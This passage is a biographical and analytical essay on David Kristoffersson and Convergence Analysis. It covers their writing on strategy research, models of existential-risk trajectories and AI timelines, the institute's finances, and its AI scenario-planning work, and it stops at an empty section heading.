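# David Kristoffersson's strategy writing and leadership at Convergence Analysis

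## How Convergence began and its case for strategy research, 2017 to 2020

David Kristoffersson co-founded Convergence Analysis, a small non-profit that studies how to reduce existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Kristoffersson has a degree in computer engineering. *Proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp*, from early 2018, includes a biography of Kristoffersson, who helped organise this training camp for AI safety researchers. Kristoffersson had been a software engineer and an R&D project manager at the telecoms company Ericsson, leading 30 engineers who built programming tools for many-core processors. Over the previous year, Kristoffersson had done contract work for the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and then collaborated with Convergence on existential risk strategy.

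*Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024) describes Convergence from 2017 to 2021 as a research collaboration between Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain that drew in various other people. Convergence became an institute with a team of ten only in 2024.

The collaboration took place within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Most of the essays appeared on the EA Forum, and often also on LessWrong, a related discussion site with a strong interest in AI. Many readers there accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, which leads easily to concern about existential risk. Bostrom had already opened up a field of such questions called macrostrategy, which the EA Forum defines as the study of how present-day actions may influence humanity's long-term future. Convergence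 Analysis called its own work strategy research.

### The 2019 essay

*A case for strategy research* (2019) explained what that phrase meant and why anyone should fund the work. Siebe Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson offered it partly as the motivation for founding Convergence. Rozendal wrote the text as a research assistant, Shovelain supplied many of the ideas, and Kristoffersson did much of the editing, so the argument is only partly Kristoffersson's.

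Rozendal and colleagues consider what a movement that wants to do the most good should find out once it has roughly settled what "good" means. They divide the work into four levels. Values research, which is more or less ethics, is about what to value, and it produces a high-level goal such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research is about how best to reach that goal, for example how to divide money and people between risks according to their size and timing. Tactics research is about how to carry out a chosen plan. If the plan includes easing the competition around human-level AI, a tactical question is how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments. The lowest level is implementation, which covers any way of acting on the results, such as lobbying, hiring or commissioning more research.

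They call this chain the research spine, and each level informs the one below it. People who skip strategy still have an implicit one. The essay gives the naive example of trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important. In a young field, such implicit models are often wrong because nobody has tested them against criticism or results.

Two other kinds of research support the spine. Informing research studies what the world is like. Improvement research makes other research better, for instance by importing a method from economics or asking how far moral philosophers should trust intuitions. In the paper's example, someone who learns of an improved method of gene writing needs a strategic picture to see which risks and plans it affects.

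They define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". The definition is deliberately loose, and in a footnote they prefer a broad reading that counts informing and improvement work as strategy research if it matters for strategy. This makes the thesis easier to accept but harder to test, because much ordinary fact-finding about AI or pandemics then counts as strategy research. The term is also not sharply separated from other EA terms. AI strategy is strategy research about AI risk. GiveWell, which recommends charities, does strategy research when it picks its priority programmes and something closer to tactics research when it evaluates a charity.

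Strategy research pays best, they argue, under three conditions:

- the community knows roughly what it wants;
- further reflection on values is unlikely to change that goal much;
- the field has not yet reached strategic clarity.

Strategic uncertainty means not knowing which actions towards a goal are valuable, insignificant or harmful. To show that the existential risk field was in this state, the authors contrasted it with strategic clarity, in which people would know who the relevant actors are, what actions are open to them, how the future might develop from those actions, which sequences of actions make good plans, how to rank the plans, and that they had missed no important consideration. The field, they wrote, had only a basic grasp of each. Few would have disagreed in 2019, but perhaps no field could ever show that it had missed no important consideration. A LessWrong reader reasonably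 asked whether Convergence had come across any domain with strategic clarity.

Research on an uncertain question is worthwhile only if the answer matters and is within reach. To show that answers can matter, the authors cite the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks, each of which redirected the field's priorities. Bostrom calls such a discovery a crucial consideration, one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. The authors also list open questions whose answers would shift priorities, such as how likely civilisation is to recover after a collapse. They claim only that some attempts to answer such questions can succeed, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which.

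### Why not just act and learn?

Rozendal and colleagues accept that acting is one way to learn, since nobody can find out how receptive policymakers are to existential risk without talking to some, but they warn that it can also do harm. Someone who approaches the wrong officials, or approaches the right ones clumsily, may make governments less likely to take the subject seriously, and such damage is hard to foresee and hard to undo. They consider strategy research safer because its advice is general and further removed from action, which leaves time to catch mistakes.

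The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. If tactics and implementation depend on strategy, as in the spine, then an error in strategy affects everything below it. Distance from action gives people more chances to notice the error, but it also delays the feedback that would expose it. The authors list several ways strategy research could do harm. It may turn up information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous to discover or spread. For example, a study that maps possible catastrophes could give ideas to malicious or careless people. Bad work can confuse the people it should guide, and work that overstates the uncertainty can hold back careful actors while careless ones go ahead. Much of the research may also waste money and talent. The authors concede that they discuss these harms only briefly.

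The LessWrong discussion was mostly about the hazards. Wei Dai had heard that a fair amount of AI strategy work was done privately, at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI, and guessed from the acknowledgements that the authors were not in touch with the people doing it. One author agreed and hoped for a parallel public discussion. Another reader thought public strategy work probably had negative expected value, because good work runs into information hazards and bad work creates confusion. The reply pointed to good work that was public and harmless, such as Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*. The reader answered that this work had been produced privately and then published, rather than produced through public discussion. That distinction is sound, and it counts against the essay's advice that researchers post their rough, unpublished models, though the essay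 made an exception for anything hazardous.

Based on this diagnosis, Convergence recommended that researchers write up their implicit models even where these fall short of academic standards, and that organisations reward them for it. It advised donors to fund new strategy groups through hits-based giving, which accepts many failures in exchange for a few large successes. It encouraged newcomers to take internships, publish a simple model of some strategic topic, or start an organisation. Convergence was itself looking for support and so had an interest in this advice, though that is no reason to think the advice wrong.

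The authors leave open three considerations that could weaken the case for strategy research. Its insights may never reach anyone able to act on them, in which case lobbying would be a better use of effort. Other people may be about to do something irreversible, such as passing a premature national AI policy, which would make damage control urgent. There may also be too little time, and they write that the more likely human-level AI is to arrive early, the stronger the case for acting on one's best current guess. In 2019 they were too uncertain about AI timelines, the estimates of when AI capabilities or effects will arrive, to act as if time were short. Five years later, Kristoffersson and Cheng wrote that timelines had shortened.

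### The S-curve model

Rozendal and colleagues base their recommendations on a model in which, as a field matures, the cumulative value of each level of research follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

Two things hold back research in the early phase. People may still be unclear about the level above, so they work on questions that later turn out not to matter. The problems are also "messy, entangled, and vague", with no established way of tackling them, so somebody has to clarify the concepts and find the central questions before much else can happen. In the middle phase, answers from the level above rule out irrelevant questions, each good piece of work suggests several more, and growth is exponential. By the late phase, researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information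 nobody has, or belong to the level below, where effort now achieves more. The resulting rule of thumb is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new ...".

The rule applies only to marginal effort. Moral philosophers should not all retrain, since their skills are specialised, and some tactics research is worth doing early because it may clear up strategic questions or build capacity for later. The authors also use the model to answer the complaint that effective altruists think too much and do too little. They reply that the movement is still mostly doing research and will act more as it learns more.

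They give no formula. A logistic curve, the standard S-shape, can serve as an illustration. Let *t* be the maturity of the field in arbitrary units, with zero at the midpoint, and let the cumulative value of strategy research be

V(*t*) = 100 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

The ceiling is 100 and the slope parameter is 1. The marginal value, which is what a little more progress adds, is V(100 − V)/100. At the midpoint, V is 50 and the marginal value is 25. Three units to either side of the midpoint, the marginal value is about 4.5.

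The authors conclude that further strategy research is highly valuable because the field is immature, but immaturity alone does not support that conclusion. In their own model, progress is slow while a field is immature. On the illustrative curve, effort at *t* = −3 produces less than a fifth as much progress as at the midpoint, and exactly as much as at *t* = 3, when the subject is nearly exhausted.

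One way to rescue it is to compare levels. Suppose, again only for illustration, that values research and tactics research follow the same curve, with values research reaching its midpoint four units before strategy and tactics research four units after. The marginal values are then:

| Maturity of the field | Values research | Strategy research | Tactics research |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 19.7 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
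| 0 | 1.8 | 25.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 19.7 |

At −3, strategy research beats tactics research by about fifty to one, so slow progress is compatible with doing strategy before tactics. But values research beats both. With these numbers, strategy research ranks first only between −2 and 2. The essay's argument therefore requires the field to be immature in strategy and mature in values, and it depends almost entirely on the condition that further reflection will not much change the goal of reducing existential risk. The essay assumes this condition more than it argues for it.

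The other way to save the argument is to treat early work as an investment. Moving the field from −3 to 0 adds about 45 units of value, or 15 per step, well above the 4.5 available at the start. But a donor who stops after one step gets about 7, and so does a field that runs out of time at that point. The worry about timelines, which the authors list among "other considerations", belongs at the centre of the argument because a slow early phase is worth funding only if there is time to get past it.

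### The exchange with Max

The most searching criticism on the EA Forum came from a commenter addressed in replies as Max, very probably Max Daniel. Daniel was in the first cohort of the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme and then helped to run it. Max welcomed the framework but doubted the main recommendation, and described these objections as weakly held.

Max thought the spine should run in both directions, with tactics constantly correcting strategy. In Max's view, there was little room left for strategy research done without tactics or data, and EA had mostly used it up in existential risk. Max was sure there were more crucial considerations but doubted that people could find them by thinking at their desks. If such research had high marginal value, Max argued, what the Future of Humanity Institute and others had spent on it should have produced more specific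 results in the previous five years. Max preferred "easy wins" in informing research, such as better data on the inputs and outputs of AI development, a list of capability milestones for forecasters, or interviews with American officials about their understanding of AI. Max also asked for examples of valuable past strategy research and asked how Convergence meant to do more.

Kristoffersson conceded that the spine glossed over important dynamics and that strategy research entirely free of tactics and data would not be useful. Kristoffersson also agreed that outside researchers who tried to settle in the abstract how to divide resources between risks could easily be wasting their time, but thought work on sub-questions that would inform the division was more promising. Kristoffersson called the request for examples a very good point and was considering two follow-up posts, one on concrete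 projects and one setting out a research agenda. Rozendal, answering separately, said the essay should have warned against changing the environment under uncertainty rather than "interacting" with it, since working in government to see how it operates is informative and fairly safe.

Kristoffersson did not change position on the main issue, maintaining that valuable strategy research could be done with a modest amount of data and that which data to gather was itself a strategic question. Kristoffersson also argued that the whole cluster of ideas about existential risk had come out of something one would call research, and that the field needed more research of that type, though different in some important way, but did not say how it should differ.

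Kristoffersson and Max disagreed about where the field stood on the S-curve. Kristoffersson wrote that people were "just scratching the surface", which is the left-hand end, while Max placed desk-based strategy research near the right-hand end. Max's evidence, a thin five-year record, is consistent with both views because progress is slow at both ends of the curve. Some of the dispute is also about definitions, since several of Max's easy wins would count as strategy research under the essay's broad definition.

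Max saw that the two views led to different predictions, and said that Convergence could prove the sceptic wrong by delivering valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson agreed and hoped to do so sooner rather than later, but added that foundational research might need time to produce results. The challenge was fair but rather loose, since neither of them said what would count as valuable or who would judge. Kristoffersson's point about foundational research also gave Convergence a reason to ask for more time.

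### What Convergence published next

In January 2020, *Four components of strategy research* (Aird, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020) gave a partial answer to how one might do strategy research. Michael Aird had joined the group's writers by then, and the post combines passages by Aird, Shovelain, Rozendal and Kristoffersson.

Strategy research starts with mapping the space, which means listing the possible interventions and the consequences worth worrying about. After listing a few interventions, a researcher can look for others that lie between them, beyond them or "perpendicular" to them, meaning totally different. The next part is constructing strategies from several interventions, because interventions interact and judging them singly is a mistake. Funding doctorates in biosecurity, recruiting senior researchers to the field and introducing experts to policymakers may do more together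 than apart, and the order matters. Modelling causality then links each strategy to the outcomes people care about, with a diagram or with numbers. Prioritising between strategies means comparing their expected value, on the assumption that the best are far better than the typical ones. The authors expect people to move back and forth between these four parts, and say that tactics research has the same parts at a more concrete level.

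A reader asked what was new in this. Aird replied that a good framework often seems intuitive, as the basic ideas of supply and demand do, and that making it explicit can still help people think. That reply is reasonable but limited. The post has useful lists of questions, but it doesn't take any one problem through all four steps, so it only outlines the method Max asked for.

In another comment, Aird was asked about the hardest step and agreed that it was probably causal modelling, but suspected that people underrate mapping because it is easy to map part of a space and mistake it for most of it. Aird thought some of EA's biggest successes had come from mapping, such as noticing that AI safety, famine in a nuclear winter or wild animal welfare might be worth considering at all. If so, a great deal depends on how much remains unmapped, which Max and Kristoffersson could not agree on.

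Aird published *Crucial questions for longtermists* in July 2020. He wrote it for Convergence Analysis, basing it partly on ideas and earlier writings by Shovelain and Kristoffersson. It assumes longtermism, mostly sets moral questions aside, and collects the strategic questions that longtermists disagree on or that some of them seem not to have noticed. Aird sorts them into big-picture questions, emerging technologies, specific risks such as nuclear weapons and totalitarianism, and factors that affect many risks, such as war or the quality of institutions. He divides broad questions into narrower ones. For example, "How will 'leverage over the future' change over time?" includes the question of whether longtermist causes will stay neglected. Linked documents contain notes and reading for each topic.

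Aird called the collection an aid to thought, a kind of research agenda and a structured reading list. It comes close to the agenda that Kristoffersson had told Max might follow. It is also a map of questions, and Aird left the attempt to answer them to future work. (The group's essays on existential risk as movement through a space of possible worlds, from the same period, did offer a model of their own.)

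A month later, Daniel (2020), in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, asked the forum whether anyone had found a major new insight since 2015. Tobias Baumann answered that nobody had, at Daniel's threshold, and that the value lay in smaller insights and in refining and spreading older ideas. Lukas Gloor offered several candidates, among them the long-term risk from malevolent people in power. Neither listed anything by Convergence, but this means little, because its essays were recent and most of them aimed to organise ideas. A later forum essay, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, reviewed an academic collection on longtermism and found almost nothing both new and useful for decisions. It treated this as weak evidence that the ideas were running out, since such books may exist mainly to win academic respectability.

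Daniel still thought that the easy progress had already been made, and that the remaining work needed specialists and a division of labour more like that in academia. In September 2020, Daniel wrote that ten thorough studies of different sub-questions would be preferable to ten shallow takes on one immediately practical question, even if eight of the thorough studies proved useless. Daniel and Kristoffersson now held similar views on this point.

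## The 2020 essays on the paths and timing of existential risk

Convergence published a model for thinking about some of Aird's questions five months before the list came out. *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (Kristoffersson and Shovelain, 2020) treats human history as movement through a state space, where each point is a possible state of the world and each path is a possible history. Shovelain developed the core ideas and helped with the writing, while Kristoffersson was the lead writer and editor. They thought that people working on existential risk used key concepts too loosely, and that a shared picture would let them see where they disagreed.

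### A map with two edges

The simplest version of the map has two axes. One measures the world's distance from a future with unfriendly AI, meaning advanced AI that causes an existential catastrophe. The other measures its distance from a future with friendly AI, in which society has become wise and coordinated enough, perhaps with the AI's help, to rule out such catastrophes for good. The world starts with both coordinates above zero. Once either drops below zero, the world is in an absorbing state, which it can never leave.

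Technological progress tends to bring both edges closer, because more powerful technology makes more extreme outcomes possible, both good and bad. The important question is which edge the world reaches first. The map has no time axis, so a path shows where the world goes but not how fast. Estimating the speed requires a separate model of AI timelines. Kristoffersson and Shovelain expect the speed to be uneven, since a few discrete insights could cause sudden advances between long periods of little change. They mention that Convergence had a mathematical model of timelines but do not present it.

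Nobody knows exactly where the world is or where it is heading, so the full model replaces the single point with a probability distribution over positions. A transition matrix, which holds the probability of moving from each position to every other, updates the distribution at each step. The result is roughly a random walk with a drift in some direction, and the probability of each ending is the share of the distribution that eventually crosses that edge. The essay has no numbers, but a toy case shows the idea. Suppose the world is two steps from friendly AI and one step from unfriendly AI, and each step is equally likely to bring either one closer, without setting back the other. Friendly AI comes first only if the first two steps are both towards it, so its chance is 1/4.

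The map can't produce a real forecast until someone defines its unit of distance. Kristoffersson and Shovelain suggest work hours, bits of information, computational time, actual time and probabilistic distance. They accept that a full specification needs one of these but choose none, though they like the idea of using several together. If distance means expected years, the outcome with the smaller coordinate is by definition the one expected first, so the map only restates a timeline forecast. If it means something like the improbability of an outcome, one must already know how likely each outcome is to place the world on the map. Work hours avoid both problems, but nobody knows how many hours friendly AI would take.

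Even without units, the map can help two researchers find where they disagree. They may agree about how far a new safety programme would bend the world's path but disagree about whether to fund it, because one of them thinks unfriendly AI is much easier to build. On that researcher's map, the world starts so close to the bad edge that it crosses before the path has time to bend. The two can then focus their argument on the starting point.

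### Rozendal's rule

Siebe Rozendal, the main writer of the essay on strategy research, drew the most practical consequence in a comment under Kristoffersson and Shovelain's essay. Rozendal pointed out that, on the map, whether research is good depends on how far away the good and bad outcomes already are. It therefore can't be enough, as a common-sense rule would have it, that the research moves a field further towards the good outcome than towards the bad one.

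In Rozendal's example, friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10. Research helps only if it advances friendly AI at least ten times as much as unfriendly AI. A project that moves the world 10 units towards friendly AI and 1 towards unfriendly AI leaves 90 and 9, which is still ten to one. A project that moves it 5 and 1 units leaves 95 and 9, or about 10.6 to one, which is a worse position even though the project advanced friendly AI five times as much as unfriendly AI.

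The ratio matters because it shows how much faster progress towards friendly AI must be than progress towards unfriendly AI for friendly AI to come first. If the world approaches both outcomes at steady speeds, progress towards friendly AI must be more than ten times as fast from the original position, and more than 10.6 times as fast after the second project. The rule can also be stated in percentages, which don't require the two axes to share a unit. A project must cut the distance to friendly AI by at least as large a percentage as it cuts the distance to unfriendly AI.

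The rule still depends on several assumptions. Reaching one outcome must rule out the other, as Rozendal noted. Whoever applies the rule must know the distance to each outcome, on a scale where zero means the outcome has been reached and all units are equal, and must know the project's effect on each axis. The project must have a one-time effect that leaves later speeds unchanged, and it must be work that nobody else would have done.

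Relying on the ratio of the distances also assumes that luck plays no part. In the toy random walk, a world four steps from friendly AI and two from unfriendly AI has a 3/16 chance of the good outcome, while a world two steps from friendly AI and one from unfriendly AI has a 1/4 chance. The ratio is two to one in both, but the more distant outcome is more likely to come first by luck when both distances are shorter. Timing matters too, since a project that brings both outcomes a tenth closer keeps the ratio at ten to one but leaves everyone less time to change course.

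Rozendal thought the rule could guide technology policy. Using the same distances, a funder might refuse any project whose ratio is below ten, or one with even a 1% chance of a very large step towards unfriendly AI. Rozendal saw enforcement as the main difficulty, because China, the United States and the European Union are competing, and suggested that researchers could at least apply the test to their own work and discount for their optimism about it. This reminded Aird of an older post by Shovelain and Ozzie Gooen, so some of this thinking probably predates the map.

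### Speeding up, turning and the ridge

Adam Shimi, a researcher in distributed computing who was thinking of moving to AI safety, used the picture differently, imagining the world's current motion as an arrow. Research on computing lengthens the arrow, moving the world faster along its present path, while safety research turns it. Shimi argued that anyone unsure that the present direction is right should prefer to turn the arrow. Kristoffersson agreed that general technological development lengthens the arrow, and replied that this was "exactly the kind of intuition it's meant to carry".

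The arrow is a helpful image, but real projects seldom change only its direction or only its length. Cheaper computing may hasten dangerous AI more than safe AI, which would also turn the arrow. Safety research can lengthen the arrow as well as turn it. In a later LessWrong comment, Kristoffersson credited Shovelain with the argument that alignment researchers may work closer than ordinary AI researchers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and so may speed it up more. He thought the argument reasonable but on balance favoured the alignment work under discussion.

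Convergence returned to this problem in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023), a post about research that tries to make an AI's reasoning understandable. Mckernon and Shovelain warn that a model people understand better is also easier to make more powerful. They consider it much safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because developers could use findings about its plans to improve its planning. They weigh safety against danger as in Rozendal's rule, but without the coordinates, which their advice doesn't need.

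In August 2023 a forum user, nathanhb, objected to the whole idea of picking research that favours safety. He or she described the way to safe AI as a narrow ridge with deadly falls on both sides and illusory shortcuts to power and wealth over the drops. In nathanhb's view, the dangerous stretch would begin when a short-sighted person could give a model internet access, tell it to make a lot of money, and have it succeed. The commenter thought this was only a few years off, whatever safety researchers did, so carefully selecting research projects was a distraction from safety work and governance.

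The objection is strong against the half of Rozendal's rule that concerns speed. If companies are rushing towards dangerous AI anyway, the little that a safety researcher adds to their speed hardly matters. But how much the project adds to safety still matters, and the commenter wanted more safety research. The ridge puts danger beside the whole route instead of at one edge, but Kristoffersson and Shovelain had allowed for other geometries, so it is less of an alternative to their map than it looks.

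That was one of eight extensions they listed. Others included separate maps for particular risks, better measurement of the world's position, a system for allocating resources, and a software simulator for trying out scenarios. When Shimi asked whether the diagrams would also show uncertainty and speed, Kristoffersson said that further work would include them. His LessWrong profile lists no simulator or sequel. After two 2020 posts on harmful side effects, the next post listed is the 2024 announcement of the institute. Kristoffersson and Shovelain had warned that the approach would do little good without calibration or more applied work. As far as the published record shows, neither followed, and the approach remained a vocabulary for discussing strategy.

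### Deciding what to publish

One of those two posts, Aird and Shovelain's *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do* (2020), addresses the problem that had worried LessWrong readers of the strategy research essay. It builds on an earlier post by Shovelain and Andrés Gómez Emilsson, and is part of *Information hazards and downside risks*, a Convergence Analysis series on how well-meant work can do harm. Aird and Shovelain thank Kristoffersson for comments and edits, so the post is not really Kristoffersson's work, though it appears on the profile.

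Aird and Shovelain wanted a quick test for when to worry about a piece of information, since constant worry would paralyse people. The test is based on the information's potency, which is how much it could affect people, and its counterfactual rarity, which is how few others already know it or will soon find it out. What someone had for breakfast isn't potent. The knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible is potent, but everyone has it, so the useful response is to control uranium rather than to keep the secret. A new way to engineer a virus would be both potent and rare, and whoever finds one should think hard before going further. They could publish anyway, share only a part, tell only a few people, or drop the research and watch whether others take it up. Aird and Shovelain don't say which option suits which case.

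Rarity is harder to judge because it depends on what strangers are about to discover. A reader quoted the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who recommends showing a worrying idea to three trusted people first and widening the circle slowly. His reason is that a 1% chance of causing human extinction feels negligible to each person taking it. If a hundred people each take that chance independently, the probability that at least one of them causes extinction is about 63%.

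### Existential risk within a lifetime

The state space essay leaves open whether the world will reach an edge in 5 years or in 50 or more. Three weeks earlier, Kristoffersson had argued in *The 'far future' is not just the far future* (2020) that even 50 years is soon enough to change how people should talk about existential risk. Effective altruists often justified work on it by the enormous number of people who might live later. Bostrom, for example, had estimated that about 10^38 potential lives are lost for every century of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies. Kristoffersson took that argument seriously but denied that the case for working on existential risk depends on it.

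Kristoffersson wrote that most people in the field expect a great technological transformation within 50 years, which will bring flourishing, catastrophe or some other large change. The evidence was a 2017 survey of AI experts, whose median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and Kristoffersson's personal impression that people in the field held similar views. The world's median age was then 29.6 and life expectancy at birth was 72.2, so the average person could expect to be alive in 40 years. These figures give a person of average age roughly an even chance of seeing human-level AI. Kristoffersson therefore wanted to replace the phrase "far future" with "future" for work of this kind.

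The premise partly describes what a community believed. In another forum exchange at the time, Kristoffersson acknowledged that some people in the field did not think the transformation was likely, and claimed only that a large majority did.

Kristoffersson reused the essay five years later. In March 2025 the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on making the transition to AGI go well. A commenter called zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, was disappointed. One reason zdgroff gave was that, for an altruist, prioritising existential risk over other causes seems to require longtermism and possibly "fanatical" views, which let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh everything else.

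Kristoffersson called this "clearly incorrect", thought the word "fanatical" uncharitable, and replied that one only has to think the catastrophe is close enough in time to prioritise existential risk. Kristoffersson quoted the 2020 essay and explained that 50 years had been a conservative choice even then. Kristoffersson's own figure might have been 20 to 30 years in 2020 and might be 10 by 2025.

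### Is a near risk enough?

Nearness answers part of the charge, because if a catastrophe would kill people alive today, one can care about preventing it without giving any weight to the distant future. But "merely" is too strong, because priority also depends on the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it. Suppose eight billion people are alive, the only danger would kill them all within ten years, and a programme costs $1 billion. All the other figures in this table are invented too.

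| Risk within ten years | Share of that risk the programme removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8 million | $125 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 10% | 0.001% | 8,000 | $125,000 |

The danger is equally near in every row. If a good global health charity can save a life for $5,000, the programme is forty times better than the charity in the first row and twenty-five times worse in the other two. In those two rows, the programme has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, so a donor who chose it would be betting on a tiny probability even though the calculation counts only living people. Worries about fanaticism can therefore arise without longtermism.

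In early 2020 the forum discussed AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's estimate that there was about a 90% chance AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from longtermists. Kristoffersson replied that the remaining 10% sounded like "a problem of catastrophic proportions". His reply fills in the first column of the table but not the second, where people disagree most.

They had already argued about this under the "far future" essay. Michael St. Jules thought that for someone who cares only about people who exist now, or will exist anyway, the case for reducing existential risk was much weaker than the case for global health. David Denkenberger replied that two analyses found that AI safety work and food supplies for a nuclear winter would save present lives more cheaply than global health work, despite uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Aird cited a rougher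 estimate by Gregory Lewis of about $10,000 per year of life, which is worse than the best global health work but better than extra health spending in rich countries. St. Jules answered that the analyses of existential risk rest on subjective judgements, whereas randomised trials support the health charities GiveWell recommends. These estimates are too far apart for the date of the catastrophe to settle the matter. Moving it from 25 years away to 10 changes the table very little, since most people now alive would still be alive in 25 years.

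In the 80,000 Hours discussion, zdgroff agreed that even without longtermism, existential risk work could beat ordinary public spending, but not that it could beat the best work on animal welfare or global health. Michael Dickens similarly wrote that one can care about existential risk without longtermism, but that making it the top priority probably takes longtermism or something like it, because work against factory farming looks far more cost-effective in the near term.

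Kristoffersson objected that ranking factory farming first requires two contested assumptions: that animals have a moral weight not too far from that of humans, and that their suffering matters more than improving the chances that "humanity and life in general" survive. Dickens needs only a weaker version of the first. If sparing a thousand hens a year of suffering costs as much as giving one person another year of life, the two are equally good even when a hen counts for a thousandth of a human. The second assumption is closer to the real dispute, but it also weakens Kristoffersson's own case, because someone who values the survival of humanity and life in general, beyond the lives of those now living, already values something very like the long-run future.

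## Relaunching Convergence as an AI institute, 2021 to 2026

When Max asked Convergence in 2019 to deliver valuable strategy research within a few years, it was still a loose collaboration. Kristoffersson and Cheng write that between 2021 and 2023 it laid the foundation for a research institution and built a larger team. Its tax returns, reproduced by the charity database Siviq, show that it received $809,396 in 2021 and spent less than $60,000. In 2022 it still spent little, and most of its research money went to two outside projects it hosted, Modeling Cooperation, which studies competition between AI developers, and Technologies for Pandemic Defense.

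| Year | Income | Total spending | Own strategy research | Hosted projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $251,000 | $136,198 | $11,708 | $75,985 |
| 2023 | $336,147 | $667,844 | $284,517 | $200,037 |
| 2024 | $964,890 | $978,010 | $701,434 | $55,258 |

The rest of the spending was on management. Convergence began 2023 with a little over $1 million and spent about a third of it that year, mostly on recruiting and paying researchers. The returns for all three years list no employees, because Convergence paid its people as contractors.

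The returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 list Kristoffersson as CEO, with a 40-hour week, and the EA Forum also gives the title "CEO of Convergence". Shovelain is listed as president of the board in the 2022 and 2023 returns. The Siviq copy of the 2024 return lists Shovelain as "President & CEO" and Kristoffersson as CEO, which may be a slip, since it also misspells Shovelain's name. Kristoffersson answers to a board with three voting members: fellow co-founder Shovelain, Kristian Rönn and Andrew Stewart.

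### The launch and its three programmes

Kristoffersson and Deric Cheng announced the institute on 7 March 2024. Cheng had been a software engineer before turning to AI policy, and according to his profile on The Org, a staff directory site, he designed Convergence's theory of change and managed the launch. In the announcement, they gave the team's size as ten. A year later, Convergence reported that it had eight people at the start of 2024 and nine at the end, so the ten may have included some people outside the core staff.

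The theory of change has three parts, each with its own programme: to understand the problem, to describe concretely what people can do about it, and to get that information to those who need it.

Scenario research, later called AI Clarity, was meant to improve understanding of where AI could lead. Kristoffersson and Cheng argued that the possible outcomes ranged from a flourishing world without work to the collapse of society, and that hardly anyone was studying how likely they were or what would cause them. The governance programme was a response to a lack of policy analysis. Dozens of people had called for particular AI policies, but few had examined whether those policies were feasible, whether they would work, or what harm they might do. A policymaker or chief executive who wanted an informed view had to spend weeks on scattered sources. The third programme, AI Awareness, was based on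 the assumption that the public had heard of AI risk but knew little about how it might arise soon, and even less about what governments could do.

The first programme is strategy research as the 2019 essay defines it, and much of the second is tactics research. Convergence was now doing both at the same time instead of settling the strategy first, which fits the essay's caveat that short timelines favour acting sooner.

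### How the scenario method works

*AI Clarity*, Convergence Analysis' research agenda for the first programme, sets out the method. It starts from the limits of forecasting. Experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at prediction, debated those risks for months in a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2023. Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, but their estimates of the probability stayed far apart. Convergence concluded that planners shouldn't wait for forecasters to agree. With scenario planning, they can work out several plausible futures and test their plans against all of them.

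A scenario here is a possible path of AI development and deployment, including what happens in society. Researchers first identify how AI could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe and collect published scenarios. They then choose parameters, the variables that distinguish scenarios, and combine their values to produce new ones. In the second half of the work, they collect proposed strategies, judge how each would perform in each scenario, and recommend those that best reduce existential risk across all plausible scenarios. This process is close to the four components of strategy research from 2020, except that researchers now map possible futures as carefully as they map possible interventions.

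Researchers from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took part in a study group that Convergence founded, and the centre has published a full example of the first half. Its staff began with 25 parameters and kept the nine that were most independent of one another, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries have agreed to restrict the most dangerous models. Each parameter is either true or false, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. They then threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical scenarios.

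The scenarios depend heavily on which combinations the Centre's staff ruled out. One of their rules was that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI had already sped up AI research to that degree. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. If the two governments start racing earlier, someone who planned with these scenarios will have prepared for the wrong futures. The staff acknowledged that such judgements vary from person to person, and had outside experts look for mistakes.

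The second half is also difficult, because a strategy can be "best" across all scenarios in more than one sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strategy A lowers existential risk by 8 percentage points if transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale, arrives early, and by 1 point if it arrives late. Strategy B lowers the risk by 4 points either way. A planner who wants the best result in the worst case should choose B. One who wants the best average result should choose A if the chance of early arrival is above 3/7, or about 43%, and so needs a forecast of when TAI will arrive. This supports Convergence's description of scenario planning as a complement to forecasting rather than a replacement.

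Convergence gave priority to scenarios in which TAI arrives soon (in under 15 years in the launch announcement, ten in the agenda), because these leave society the least time to prepare. That reasoning is sound even if early arrival is unlikely, provided the chance isn't negligible.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (December 2024), written with Sammy Martin of the funder Polaris Ventures, comes closest among Convergence's own publications to completing the method. It compares three strategies: cooperation between the leading developers, an attempt by one side to gain a decisive lead, and a global moratorium. It assesses how each would fare depending on how soon TAI arrives and how hard it is to align (to make it act as people intend). The report followed up a June 2024 essay, which argued that people in AI governance seldom state a "theory of victory", an account of what success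 would look like. The essay offered three candidates: an international moratorium, a single powerful AI that keeps the others in check, and faster development of defensive technology.

### Promises and results

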